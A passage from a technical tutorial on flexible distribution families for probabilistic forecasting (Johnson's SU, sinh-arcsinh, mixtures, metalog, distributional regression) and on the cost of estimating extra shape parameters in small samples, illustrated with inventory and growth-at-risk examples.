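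| $\gamma=-0.5$, $\delta=1$ | −1.08 | −0.16 | 1.59 | 3.58 | 8.16 |
| $\gamma=-1$, $\delta=1$ | −0.85 | −0.25 | 1.63 | 3.85 | 8.99 |

A negative $\gamma$ skews the distribution to the right, and a positive one gives the mirror image. If the shop's demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the row with $\gamma = 0$ and $\delta = 1$ implies stocks of 128, 157 and 223 units for targets of 95%, 99% and 99.9%. The heavy-tailed demand requires 127, 152 and 218, so this four-parameter family comes close even though it does not contain the true distribution. With $\gamma = -1$, the 95% stock is 133 units, the same as for the normal, but the 99% stock is 177 instead of 147, so a shop that checked only its 95% target would not notice the difference.

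In this form, $\gamma$ affects the mean and standard deviation as well as the skewness. With $\xi$ and $\lambda$ fixed at 0 and 1, changing $\gamma$ from 0 to −1 moves the mean from 0 to 1.94 and the standard deviation from 1.79 to 3.11. Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga (2026), in *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting*, use a version with rescaled parameters, two of which are the mean and the standard deviation. Their skewness parameter also has the opposite sign from $\gamma$, so forecasters have to check which version their software uses.

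Johnson's SU cannot have two peaks, a lower bound or tails lighter than the normal's. Its *kurtosis* must also be higher than that of the lognormal with the same skewness. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean in standard-deviation units, and it is 3 for the normal. For a skewness of 1, the kurtosis of a Johnson's SU distribution must exceed 4.83. The shop's gamma demand has a skewness of 1 and a kurtosis of 4.5, so no Johnson's SU distribution matches both.

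Jones and Pewsey (2009), in *Sinh-arcsinh distributions*, introduced a transformation that can also make tails lighter:

$$Y = \xi + \lambda\sinh\left(\frac{\sinh^{-1}Z+\varepsilon}{\delta}\right).$$

A positive $\varepsilon$ skews the distribution to the right. The tails are heavier than those of the normal distribution when $\delta$ is below 1 and lighter when it is above 1. If $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, the two functions cancel and $Y$ is normal.

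The inverse hyperbolic sine grows only logarithmically, so it offsets most of the stretching. Upper quantiles therefore grow like a power of $Z$, whereas in Johnson's SU they grow exponentially. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0$, $\delta = 0.5$, $\xi = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, the formula becomes $Y = 2Z\sqrt{1+Z^2}$. The standard deviation is 4, and the three upper quantiles in the table, measured in standard deviations, would be 1.58, 2.95 and 5.02. Lowering $\delta$ further makes the tail heavier, but it never becomes a power law.

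The parameters of a sinh-arcsinh distribution have fairly distinct roles. *Centre-free kurtosis orderings for asymmetric distributions* (2022) proved that the skewness parameters do not affect how two sinh-arcsinh distributions rank under two standard kurtosis orderings. The location parameter is less convenient because it is generally not the mean. *Flexible random-effects distribution models for meta-analysis* (2020) gives the formula for the mean, which involves Bessel functions.

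Rubio and Steel list other transformations of this kind, including Tukey's g-and-h. One form of the g-and-h transformation multiplies a skewed function of $Z$ by $e^{hZ^2/2}$, which produces power-law tails when $h$ is positive. Its density has no closed form, so maximum likelihood requires more computation.

### Mixing simple distributions

A *finite mixture* is a weighted sum of densities,

$$f(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

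To draw from a mixture, one first picks component $k$ with probability $w_k$ and then draws from that component. The shop's promotion weeks were an example, with normals centred on 80 and 120 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The mean of a mixture of normals is the weighted mean of the centres. Its variance is the weighted mean of the component variances plus the weighted variance of the centres. In the promotion example, the variance is $400 + 384 = 784$, so the standard deviation is 28.

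The families above usually have a single peak, but a mixture can have several. The promotion example has only one, because two normals with the same standard deviation need centres more than two standard deviations apart to form two peaks. It would have two peaks if promotions raised demand by 80 units instead of 40. Mixing normals with the same centre and different widths gives heavy tails, and moving the wider one to the right adds skewness.

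A mixture component can also be a single point, such as zero. A slow-selling product may have no demand in many weeks and Poisson sales with mean $\mu$ in the others. If the first kind of week has probability $\pi$, the probability of zero sales is $\pi + (1-\pi)e^{-\mu}$. With $\mu = 2$, this probability is 13.5% for the Poisson alone and 39.5% when $\pi = 0.3$.

A mixture of $K$ normals has $3K-1$ free parameters, so three components need eight. No single parameter controls the skewness or the tail weight, so a forecaster cannot adjust these features one at a time. The component labels are also arbitrary, because swapping two components along with their weights leaves the distribution unchanged. Likelihood fitting can also fail, for example when a component shrinks onto a single observation. Neural networks can nonetheless output the weights and component parameters, an approach called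 mixture density networks. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) classifies these as parametric forecasts.

With enough components, a normal mixture can approximate almost any density over the range of the data. Far enough into the tails, however, the widest component supplies nearly all the probability, so the tail falls as fast as a normal one. The Student's t has a heavier tail only because it mixes infinitely many normals, with no upper limit on their variances.

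### Writing the quantile function directly

The other constructions start from a density or a random variable. Keelin's *metalog*, published in 2016, starts from the quantile function $Q(u)$, where $u$ is the cumulative probability. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, explain how it extends the logistic distribution. The logistic quantile function is $\mu + s\,\ell(u)$ with $\ell(u) = \log\frac{u}{1-u}$. Keelin let both $\mu$ and $s$ vary with $u$, as polynomials in $u - 0.5$, which gives

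$$Q(u) = a_1 + a_2\,\ell(u) + a_3(u-0.5)\,\ell(u) + a_4(u-0.5) + a_5(u-0.5)^2 + \dots$$

The coefficient $a_1$ is the median. The second coefficient mainly sets the width, the third the skewness and the fourth the kurtosis, while later terms refine the shape. Because $Q$ is linear in the coefficients, a forecaster can fit them to a list of quantiles by ordinary least squares. If there are as many quantiles as coefficients, the curve usually passes through all of them.

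Fitting three terms to the 0.05 quantile (34 units), median (92) and 0.95 quantile (194) of the shop's gamma demand gives $a_1 = 91.8$, $a_2 = 27.1$ and $a_3 = 16.8$. The table compares the fitted curve with the true quantiles and with a normal that has the same mean and variance as demand. The last row shows a fit of the same three terms to the logarithm of demand.

| Distribution | 1% quantile | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
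|---|---|---|---|
| True gamma demand | 21 | 251 | 327 |
| Normal | −16 | 216 | 255 |
| Metalog, three terms | 5 | 254 | 337 |
| Metalog for log demand | 19 | 290 | 514 |

The metalog fits the upper tail much better than the normal does, but gives negative demand a probability of about 0.8%. Taking logarithms rules out negative demand and improves the lower tail, but makes the 99.9% stock level far too high. Both results depend on the metalog's logistic starting point. However many terms the metalog has, its polynomials stay finite as $u$ approaches 1, so only $\ell(u)$ can grow without limit. An unbounded metalog therefore usually has exponential tails, and taking logarithms of the outcome turns the upper tail into a power law.

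The formula can also fail to describe a distribution at all. A quantile function must increase, since the 10% quantile cannot lie below the 5% quantile. The density at the quantile $Q(u)$ is $1/Q'(u)$, so the condition is

$$Q'(u) > 0 \quad \text{for all } 0 < u < 1.$$

With three terms, the derivative is

$$Q'(u) = \frac{a_2}{u(1-u)} + a_3\left[\frac{u-0.5}{u(1-u)} + \ell(u)\right],$$

which stays positive if $a_2 > 0$ and $|a_3| < 1.667\,a_2$. The gamma example passes easily, with a ratio of 0.62.

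A product with steady sales and occasional surges could have weekly demand with a 5% quantile of 80, a median of 90 and a 95% quantile of 200. But the three-term metalog through these quantiles has $a_2 = 20.4$ and $a_3 = 37.7$, so $a_3/a_2 = 1.85$. Its 10% quantile is 78.4, below its 5% quantile of 80.

With more terms, the condition becomes more complicated, and forecasters usually have to check it numerically. Keelin, Chrisman and Savage (2019), in *The Metalog Distributions and Extremely Accurate Sums of Lognormals in Closed Form*, used nine terms to describe the distribution of sums of up to 100 lognormal variables, which has no closed formula. For every combination in their table, the fitted cumulative probabilities were within 0.0014 of the true ones. They could interpolate safely between table entries because they had confirmed that each curve in the table was increasing and proved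 that a weighted average of increasing metalogs is also increasing.

Johnson's SU always has a valid quantile function, because applying an increasing function to a valid quantile function gives another valid one. *The QFlex Distribution* uses the same principle to build a family with many terms, whose quantile function remains increasing if the coefficients meet simple conditions. The metalog fits its coefficients by least squares without such conditions, so the resulting function may need a repair.

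### Why four matching moments do not fix the far tail

A distribution can match the centre of the data and still have almost any tail. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) illustrates this with an expert who states only a median and two quartiles, which match those of a standard normal. A normal, a Student's t with five degrees of freedom and a Cauchy distribution (a Student's t with one) can all fit these numbers exactly, but their 99% quantiles are 2.3, 3.1 and 21.5.

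Matching the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis is more demanding. Families with four parameters can often do it, but distributions that match on all four can still differ in the far tail. For example, a Student's t with five degrees of freedom and a Johnson's SU with $\gamma = 0$ and $\delta = 1.35$ both have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 9. A mixture of two normals with the same centre can match these values too. If all three have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the mixture gives 90% weight to a normal with standard deviation 14.5 and 10% to one with standard deviation 45.8.

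| Distribution | Stock for 99% | Demand above 200 | Demand above 300 | Demand above 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 152 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Johnson's SU | 154 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 3.1 million |
| Normal mixture | 159 | 1 in 690 | 1 in 1.6 million | practically never |

The mixture gives the highest probability of demand above 200 units and by far the lowest of demand above 300. Its excess kurtosis comes mainly from moderately large deviations, while the other two distributions get more of theirs from rare, very large ones. The fourth moment is an average, so it cannot distinguish the two cases, but it does limit the probability of large deviations. With a kurtosis of 9, the probability of a deviation of more than $k$ standard deviations in either direction is at most $9/k^4$, or about 1 in 1,100 for ten standard deviations. The probabilities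 in the table are far below this limit.

For the shop's heavy-tailed demand, with three degrees of freedom, matching four moments is impossible because the fourth is infinite. Quantiles are always finite, but matching them has the same weakness. From the median to the 99.9% quantile, the Johnson's SU with $\gamma = 0$ and $\delta = 1$ stays within seven units of this demand. At the 99.999% quantile, it gives 498 units, while the true value is 653. A thousand weeks of sales contain, on average, one observation beyond the 99.9% quantile, so they provide little evidence about which tail is right. Unless the forecaster has outside knowledge, such as a limit on how much customers can order, the choice of construction determines the forecast's tail.

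### Families that contain the normal

If the shop doesn't know whether its demand is normal or heavy-tailed, it can fit both a normal and a Laplace distribution and use whichever fits better. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the stock needed to cover demand with 99% probability is 147 units under the normal and 155 under the Laplace. If the two fit almost equally well, one unusual week can change which one is chosen and so change the stock by eight units.

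The exponential power family contains both the normal distribution, at $\beta = 2$, and the Laplace, at $\beta = 1$. A forecaster who fits $\beta$ can also get a shape between the two. With $\beta = 1.5$, for instance, the stock is 150 units. A small change in the data usually changes $\beta$ only a little. Statisticians call the normal *nested* in such a family. Unrelated families have no parameter connecting them, but a forecaster can still move gradually between them by averaging their forecasts, as stacking does, which requires fitting every candidate.

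Nesting also lets the forecaster test whether the extra parameters are needed. Jones and Pewsey point out that the normal is central to the sinh-arcsinh family, and that tests of normality based on the family are powerful against a wide range of alternatives. The forecaster compares the best total log score in the full family with the normal's best. The normal fixes two parameters, $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, so in large samples normal data would produce a gain of more than 3.0 in total log score only about 5% of the time.

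The Student's t, the usual skew-t families and Johnson's SU include the normal only as a limit, when $\nu$ or $\delta$ goes to infinity. A forecaster can use $1/\nu$ or $1/\delta$ as the parameter instead, so that zero means normal, but zero is then at the edge of the permitted range and the usual test for normality needs adjusting. In Johnson's SU, when $\delta$ is very large, $\gamma$ only shifts the curve, just as $\xi$ does, so the two cannot be estimated separately.

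When data are scarce, a forecaster may use a penalty to pull the shape parameters towards the values that give a normal distribution. In *shash*, a documentation page for their sinh-arcsinh software, Fasiolo and Wood describe a penalty on the square of one shape parameter. It hardly affects the fit when data are plentiful, but it stops the parameter from diverging to infinity in small data sets. The fitted distribution then moves gradually towards the simpler member of the family as the evidence for a different shape weakens.

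The choice of that simpler member affects the forecast. The metalog includes the logistic distribution but not the normal, so shrinking its additional terms to zero would give the shop a 99% stock of 151 units, compared with 147 when shrinking towards the normal.

### Letting predictors drive every parameter

So far, each family has had one set of parameters for all weeks. In ordinary regression, predictors such as price or season change the mean, while the spread and shape stay constant. *Distributional regression* lets predictors change every parameter of the distribution. *Generalized additive models for location, scale and shape* (Rigby and Stasinopoulos, 2005) introduced the best-known version, GAMLSS, which covers a very wide range of continuous and discrete distributions.

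For a distribution with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ and predictors $x_1, \dots, x_p$, the model has $K$ separate equations:

$$g_k(\theta_k) = \beta_{k0} + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_{kj}x_j + \text{smooth functions of the predictors}.$$

The function $g_k$, called a link, keeps each parameter in its permitted range. A standard deviation must be positive, so the forecaster usually models its logarithm. If $\log\sigma = 3.00 + 0.41\,x$, where $x$ is 1 in promotion weeks and 0 otherwise, $\sigma$ is about 20 units in ordinary weeks and 30 in promotion weeks. A similar equation for a skewness parameter would let promotions produce a longer right tail as well as a higher mean. Forecasters usually fit the parameters jointly by maximum likelihood, often with a penalty on rough curves.

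Ciarreta and colleagues used this approach for Spanish electricity prices and let two, three or all four parameters of Johnson's SU depend on predictors. The version with all four gave their best probabilistic forecasts. The table shows how many coefficients each choice would need with ten predictors and no smooth functions.

| Model | Parameters that depend on predictors | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
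| Ordinary normal regression | Mean | 12 |
| Normal GAMLSS | Mean, standard deviation | 22 |
| Johnson's SU | Mean, standard deviation | 24 |
| Johnson's SU | Mean, standard deviation, skewness | 34 |
| Johnson's SU | All four | 44 |

Each equation with predictors has an intercept and ten slopes, and each constant parameter adds one coefficient. With two years of weekly sales, the shop would have 104 observations, fewer than 2.4 for each coefficient of the largest model. A smooth seasonal curve with ten coefficients in each of the four equations would add 40 more coefficients. Ciarreta and colleagues had 730 observations in each fitting window and still used the lasso, a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

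Most of the additional coefficients describe how the shape changes, and each observation provides the least information about these changes. The smaller model, with 24 coefficients, is therefore a natural intermediate step. It allows skewness and heavy tails but assumes they are the same every week after accounting for the mean and standard deviation.

A GAMLSS forecast is still limited by the family the forecaster chose. Predictors can change the shape of a Johnson's SU distribution, but they cannot give it two peaks. *Reconciling Interpretability with Covariate-Dependent Shape Flexibility in Penalized Transformation Models* (Brachem and Kneib, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a flexible increasing curve that maps the outcome to a normal variable. The mean, the standard deviation and the curve each depend on predictors through a separate equation. The curve is typically described by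 5 to 20 numbers, so one predictor's effect on shape needs that many coefficients. Penalties shrink effects on shape that the data don't support, which brings the model closer to a normal one.

In simulations, the method recovered a shape that changed from skewed to two-peaked. When the data came from a mixture that the model could not represent exactly, it missed fine features and its intervals covered too few outcomes. The curve is flexible only over a limited range and becomes a straight line beyond it, so the forecast has normal tails.

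## What extra parameters cost in small samples

To use the Johnson's SU regression, the shop would have to estimate its 44 coefficients from 104 weeks of sales. In large samples, the average loss from estimation error follows a simple rule that forecasters can use to judge roughly when a flexible family is worth having.

### The price of a parameter

Take a family that contains the true distribution and has a single parameter, with true value $\theta_0$ and maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$. The expected log score peaks at $\theta_0$, so a small error costs approximately

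$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,J\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^2,$$

where $J$, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the expected log score curves at its peak. With $n$ independent observations, the squared error averages about $1/(nJ)$. The information cancels, and the expected loss is $1/(2n)$ per forecast. With $k$ parameters $J$ becomes a matrix, and the same calculation gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}J(\hat\theta-\theta_0)\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(J\,J^{-1}/n\big) = \frac{k}{2n}.$$

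A parameter that is hard to estimate has a large error, but the log score is also less sensitive to that error, so estimating any parameter worsens the score by the same amount. For the shop, estimating 44 coefficients worsens the log score by about $44/208 = 0.21$ per week, which is more than the 0.195 it would lose by fitting a normal distribution to the heavy-tailed demand. Estimating the 12 coefficients of an ordinary normal regression worsens the score by 0.058.

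A flexible family therefore improves forecasts on average only if the Kullback-Leibler gap it closes is larger than the error added by estimating its extra parameters. For one extra parameter, the gap must exceed $1/(2n)$. By the same quadratic approximation, this happens when the parameter's true value is more than one standard error from the value that the simple family fixes. If a distribution has a small skewness $\gamma$ and is otherwise close to normal, the gap is about $\gamma^2/12$, so a skewness parameter helps once $n$ exceeds $6/\gamma^2$. This threshold is 24 observations for a skewness of 0.5 and 150 for a skewness of 0.2.

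### AIC and Takeuchi's correction

In practice the forecaster doesn't know the gap and has to estimate it from the same data. The raw fit is a poor guide, because a larger family that contains the smaller one always fits past data at least as well. On the data used for fitting, the estimated parameters score better than the true ones by about $k/(2n)$ per observation. On new data they score worse by the same amount. Over $n$ observations, the total log score of the fit is therefore too good by about $k$. Akaike's information criterion (AIC), from 1973, subtracts this excess:

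$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f(y_i \mid \hat\theta) + 2k .$$

Lower is better, so one more parameter has to raise the total log score by more than 1.

The derivation assumes that the family is right. Takeuchi worked out the general case in 1976. If the family is wrong, the estimates scatter around their pseudo-true values with the sandwich variance, and the trace no longer equals $k$. With $J$ now the curvature at the pseudo-true values and $K$ the variance of the derivative of the log density there, the cost becomes

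$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}K)}{2n}.$$

For a normal distribution fitted to data with kurtosis $\kappa$, the trace is $(\kappa+1)/2$. Normal data have a kurtosis of 3, so the trace is 2, the number of parameters. Heavy-tailed data make the variance harder to estimate, which raises the trace above 2.

Takeuchi's criterion replaces $2k$ in the AIC with twice the trace, which the forecaster must also estimate. For the normal distribution, that means estimating the kurtosis from a short record. The estimate is often so unreliable that the simpler AIC is the safer choice.

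### Where a Student's t overtakes the normal

The Student's t distribution has one more parameter than the normal. Suppose demand follows a Student's t with unit variance and the forecaster fits either family by maximum likelihood. Under the simple rule, which adds $1/(2n)$ to the expected log-score loss for each parameter, the two families break even at a sample size of $1/(2 \times \text{gap})$, where the gap is the loss from using the best-fitting normal instead of the true distribution. With Takeuchi's correction, the expected loss is $\text{gap} + (\kappa+1)/(4n)$ for the normal and $3/(2n)$ for the Student's t, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of demand.

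| Degrees of freedom | Gap to the closest normal | Kurtosis | Break-even $n$, simple rule | Break-even $n$, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.195 | infinite | 3 | none |
| 5 | 0.047 | 9 | 11 | none |
| 10 | 0.0092 | 4 | 54 | 27 |
| 30 | 0.0009 | 3.23 | 561 | 496 |

"None" means that the corrected formula favours the Student's t at every sample size. With five degrees of freedom, for example, it penalises the normal as if it had five parameters instead of two. That cannot be right for a shop with four weeks of data.

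The larger break-even figures are also rough. The parameter $1/\nu$ cannot be negative, so in some samples its estimate is exactly zero and the extra parameter does no harm. Allowing for this lowers the break-even for 30 degrees of freedom to between 300 and 400 observations. It therefore takes hundreds of observations to benefit from modelling a mild departure from the normal, but modelling a strong one helps almost immediately.

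AIC does not reliably identify the break-even point. If demand is normal, it selects the Student's t in about 8% of large samples. When the two families are equally good, it selects the Student's t in about a third of samples. Mistakes in that case make little difference on average, because the expected log scores are the same.

Errors in estimating the extra parameters can matter more for a decision in the tail. If demand follows a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the shop needs 174 units for a 99.9% target, and a normal distribution gives 162. But with 54 weeks of data, the estimate of $1/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom, has a standard error of about 0.12, and the true value is only 0.1. An estimate of 0.2 is quite likely, and it implies a stock of 191 units even if the mean and standard deviation are exactly right. That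 is 17 units too many, a larger error than the normal's shortfall of 12.

### Very small samples

The $k/(2n)$ rule treats the loss as a parabola around the true parameters, which works only for small errors. With few observations, the estimated standard deviation is sometimes far too small, and outcomes then fall where the forecast gave them almost no density. For normal data and a plug-in normal forecast, the exact expected loss is

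$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\psi\!\left(\tfrac{n-1}{2}\right)+\log\tfrac{2}{n}\right]+\frac{n+1}{2(n-3)}-\tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The table compares it with the simple rule and with the Bayesian forecast under the flat reference prior.

| Weeks of data | Simple rule | Plug-in normal | Bayesian forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
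| 5 | 0.200 | 0.753 | 0.219 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.104 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

With three observations or fewer, the plug-in forecast has an infinite expected loss. With ten, its expected loss is 0.175 even though the family is right, which is almost as high as the loss of a normal distribution with perfectly estimated parameters on the heavy-tailed demand. Averaging over the parameters removes about 40% of the plug-in forecast's loss without adding parameters. A shop with ten weeks of sales should therefore account for parameter uncertainty before it considers a more flexible family.

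### How shape estimates fail

The rule also assumes that the likelihood has a well-behaved maximum. For shape parameters it often does not.

The degrees of freedom of a Student's t frequently run off to infinity. To see why, start from the normal fit and increase $1/\nu$ slightly from zero. The total log score changes at the rate

$$\frac{n(\hat\kappa-3)}{4},$$

where $\hat\kappa$ is the sample kurtosis. If $\hat\kappa$ is below 3, the fit gets worse and the search usually ends at the normal. In samples of ten from a normal distribution, the sample kurtosis averages only 2.45, so this is the typical outcome. It is also common when the true tails are heavy, because a short record often contains no extreme value.

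A single week can reverse the result and determine the tail of the forecast. Suppose 50 weeks of sales have a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20, no skewness and a kurtosis of 2.9. The estimate of the degrees of freedom, $\nu$, is then infinite. If the shop sells 180 units in week 51, the kurtosis rises to 4.5 and the estimate of $\nu$ falls to about eight.

Estimates of skewness parameters can also be infinite. In the skew-normal family with known location and scale, the estimate of $\alpha$ is infinite whenever every observation lies on the same side of the location. If the true $\alpha$ is 5, there is a 52% chance that ten observations all lie above it. The fitted density is then half of a bell curve, with no probability below the location. A different problem arises near $\alpha = 0$, where a little skewness has almost the same effect on the density as a small shift in location.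 The matrix $J$ has no inverse at $\alpha = 0$, so the $k/(2n)$ derivation does not apply there.

The likelihood of a mixture of normals has no maximum. If one component is centred exactly on an observation and its standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the density at that observation grows without limit, while the other component keeps the density at the remaining observations above zero. Forecasters who fit mixtures therefore need a lower bound or a prior on each component's standard deviation. The likelihood of a Student's t is also unbounded when $\nu$ is free. If the distribution is centred on one observation and its scale $s$ shrinks towards zero, that observation contributes a factor proportional to $1/s$ and each of the other $n-1$ observations a factor proportional to $s^{\nu}$, so the product grows without limit if $\nu$ is below $1/(n-1)$. Requiring $\nu$ to be above 2, so that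 the variance is finite, prevents this.

Choosing among families by fit is also less reliable in small samples. Grange (1998), in *Challenges in Modeling Demand for Inventory Optimization of Slow-Moving Items*, simulated a year of weekly demand for four slow-selling items and gave it to software that ranks distribution families by fit. With 52 weekly figures, the software mostly suggested sensible families. Retail systems often keep only monthly totals, so Grange then tried 13 four-week totals. For three of the four items, the software ranked a discrete uniform distribution first, which gives every whole number in a range the same probability. One of these items had Poisson demand averaging eight units per four weeks, and its totals ran from 3 to 14. A uniform distribution over that range gives zero probability to demand above 14, but the true probability is 1.7%.

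The simplest family can be risky too. Grange also optimised the stock of 20 items assuming that their demand was Poisson, when it was negative binomial, a family with one more parameter. The plan was calculated to meet 90.5% of demand but would have met 85.3%.

### Skewed forecasts from surveys

Macroeconomics is a hard test for flexible families because most series are quarterly and few go back more than about 50 years. *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts* (Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2021) compares normal and skew-t distributions using the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Its participants state probabilities for ranges of GDP growth and inflation in the current and next calendar year. For each of 142 surveys, Ganics and colleagues fitted both families to the average probabilities. They then combined the two years' distributions into a forecast four quarters ahead,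 with weights estimated from the previous 60 quarters, and tested 90 such forecasts.

| | GDP growth, normal | GDP growth, skew-t | Inflation, normal | Inflation, skew-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CRPS | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 46.7% | 45.6% | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 76.7% | 81.1% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Brier score for a value of 1% or less | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.124 | 0.122 |

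The two additional shape parameters made almost no difference on average. The largest gap, in the coverage of the 90% intervals for GDP growth, was four quarters out of 90. But the skew-t seemed to fit better during the 2008–09 recession. A symmetric model in which the variance of forecast errors changes over time had the best CRPS for GDP growth, 0.89, though it was not significantly better than the survey-based forecasts.

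This comparison is more favorable to the skew-t than most because its parameters came from probabilities that the participants had stated, so nobody had to infer skewness from a few past recessions. But the combined forecast mixes two distributions and can be skewed even when both are normal, so the skew-t has less to add. Ganics and colleagues also restricted the shape parameters so that the first four moments were finite, which rules out the heaviest tails.

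### The growth-at-risk dispute

Forecasters who want skewed distributions from past GDP data are fully exposed to errors in estimating shape. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016; final version 2019) made such forecasts popular with central banks. The authors used US data from 1973 onward and an index of financial conditions that is high when credit is tight. For each quarter, they estimated the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles of future growth by quantile regression, which fits a separate line for each quantile. They then chose the four parameters of a skew-t distribution to match these estimates. The lower quantiles fell sharply when financial conditions tightened, while the upper ones hardly moved. Economists call the 5% quantile growth-at-risk.

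When four parameters are fitted to four quantiles, there are no extra quantiles to average out the errors, so any error in an estimated quantile carries over into the fitted shape. The practice continues with shorter series. *Heterogeneous economic growth vulnerability across Euro Area countries under stressed scenarios* (2025) fits a skew-t through four quantiles estimated from 98 quarters per country, which leaves about five observations beyond a 95% quantile.

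In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) tested how much can be learned from such data. They fitted a Bayesian skew-t model to 177 quarters of US growth, from the second quarter of 1975 to the second quarter of 2019. The location, scale and skewness each depended on the previous quarter's growth and on two indices, one of the overall economy and one of financial conditions. The degrees of freedom were constant over time, so the model had 13 parameters in total.

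Plagborg-Møller and colleagues could estimate only the mean well. The posterior intervals for the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis were so wide that forecasters could learn very little from their movements over time. Even the average skewness was ambiguous, because the posterior had two peaks, one with a low mean and positive skewness and the other with a high mean and negative skewness. The first peak disappeared when they started the sample in 1980, so the roughly five years of data before then had created it.

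The $k/(2n)$ rule makes this result unsurprising. Estimating the three coefficients that let skewness respond to predictors lowers the expected log score by about $3/354 = 0.0085$ per quarter. By the $\gamma^2/12$ approximation, skewness would have to vary with the predictors with a standard deviation of about 0.32 to offset that loss. There was also little to gain from modelling tail weight. In a version with many individual predictors, the US degrees of freedom had a posterior median of 21.5, with quartiles of 14.6 and 31.0. Of eleven countries, only the United Kingdom had a median below 10. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues had dropped Japan and Spain because the estimation did not converge.

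They also tested the original two-step method on quarters from 1984 to 2019 that had not been used to fit it. The models gave no useful advance warning of recessions, and adding the financial index to the economic index barely changed the predictive scores.

Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, compared forecasts for 24 OECD countries from quantile regression and from GARCH models, in which the variance responds to recent surprises. The two performed similarly, and the simple GARCH(1,1) model, which needs only a few parameters beyond the mean, was if anything more accurate. The comparison suggests that most of the predictable growth risk comes from changes in the mean and variance, although it does not isolate the effect of the skew-t.

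Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella (2024), in *Modeling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Downside Risk*, argue for letting skewness change over time. Their tests strongly reject constant skewness for US growth, even when the variance can also change. They report that their model forecasts better out of sample than standard volatility models, including in the tails. It uses fewer parameters than a free regression for the shape. It carries skewness over from one quarter to the next and adjusts it after each forecast error, giving less weight to extreme errors.

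This does not directly contradict Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, since skewness can vary and still be hard to estimate from a given set of predictors. But the evidence on skewness is fragile. Delle Monache and colleagues report a sample skewness of −0.42 for 1973–2019 and −2.58 once they add the four quarters of 2020. They cannot reject symmetry in either case. If −0.42 were the true value, a constant skewness parameter would be worth including after about 34 independent observations. A changing one is much harder to justify with fewer than 200 quarters.

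The two-step method also contradicts its own assumptions. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025) proved in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* that if the extreme quantiles are linear in the predictors and the distribution is a skew-t, the degrees of freedom must be the same for all predictor values. For example, linearity makes the quantile at average financial conditions the midpoint between the quantiles at equally loose and equally tight conditions. Far enough into the tail, the heavier of those two distributions' tails dominates the midpoint, so the distribution at average conditions must have the same tail weight as the heavier one. The two-step method instead produces degrees of freedom that change with the predictors.

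Their alternative makes the logarithm of the tail exponent (which corresponds to the degrees of freedom) depend linearly on the predictors. It predicted better than the existing method in their simulations, but its basic form estimates the exponent from only the most extreme tenth of the observations, about 18 in a sample of 177 quarters. So their application uses a much longer history of the US economy.

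### Shrinking the shape towards the normal

The same quadratic approximation gives the saving from a prior that pulls the shape towards the normal. Suppose the forecaster's prior for skewness is centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$. The standard error of an estimated skewness is about $\sqrt{6/n}$ for nearly normal data, so the Bayesian estimate is approximately

$$\hat\gamma \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+6/n}.$$

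With $\tau = 0.3$, the forecaster keeps 13% of the estimated skewness after 10 observations, half after 67 and 94% after 1,000. If the prior is realistic, the expected loss is $1/(2n)$ multiplied by the same fraction. At 67 observations, this is half the expected loss from either setting the skewness to zero or estimating it freely.

Shrinkage helps only if the prior is realistic. For demand with a skewness of 1, keeping 13% of the estimate gives a nearly normal forecast, with the errors of a normal forecast. A prior with a very large $\tau$ does almost nothing to reduce estimation error. Shrinkage can also be hard to compute in a large model. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues used a prior that pushes most coefficients close to zero in a model where only the mean and variance changed. They found it too difficult to use in the full skew-t model and used ordinary normal priors there instead.

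The same idea can control the number of components in a mixture. In *Mixing it up*, Schröder (2024) models US inflation with a mixture of normals whose weights depend on economic predictors. Under the prior, an observation belongs either to the first component or to a later one; if later, it belongs either to the second or to one after that, and so on. Unneeded components receive almost no probability, so the forecaster does not have to choose the number of components in advance. Schröder prefers this to fitting a skew-t through separately estimated quantiles, because the true distribution may have several peaks. The method assumes that a few normals describe the outcome's distribution well, including its tails.

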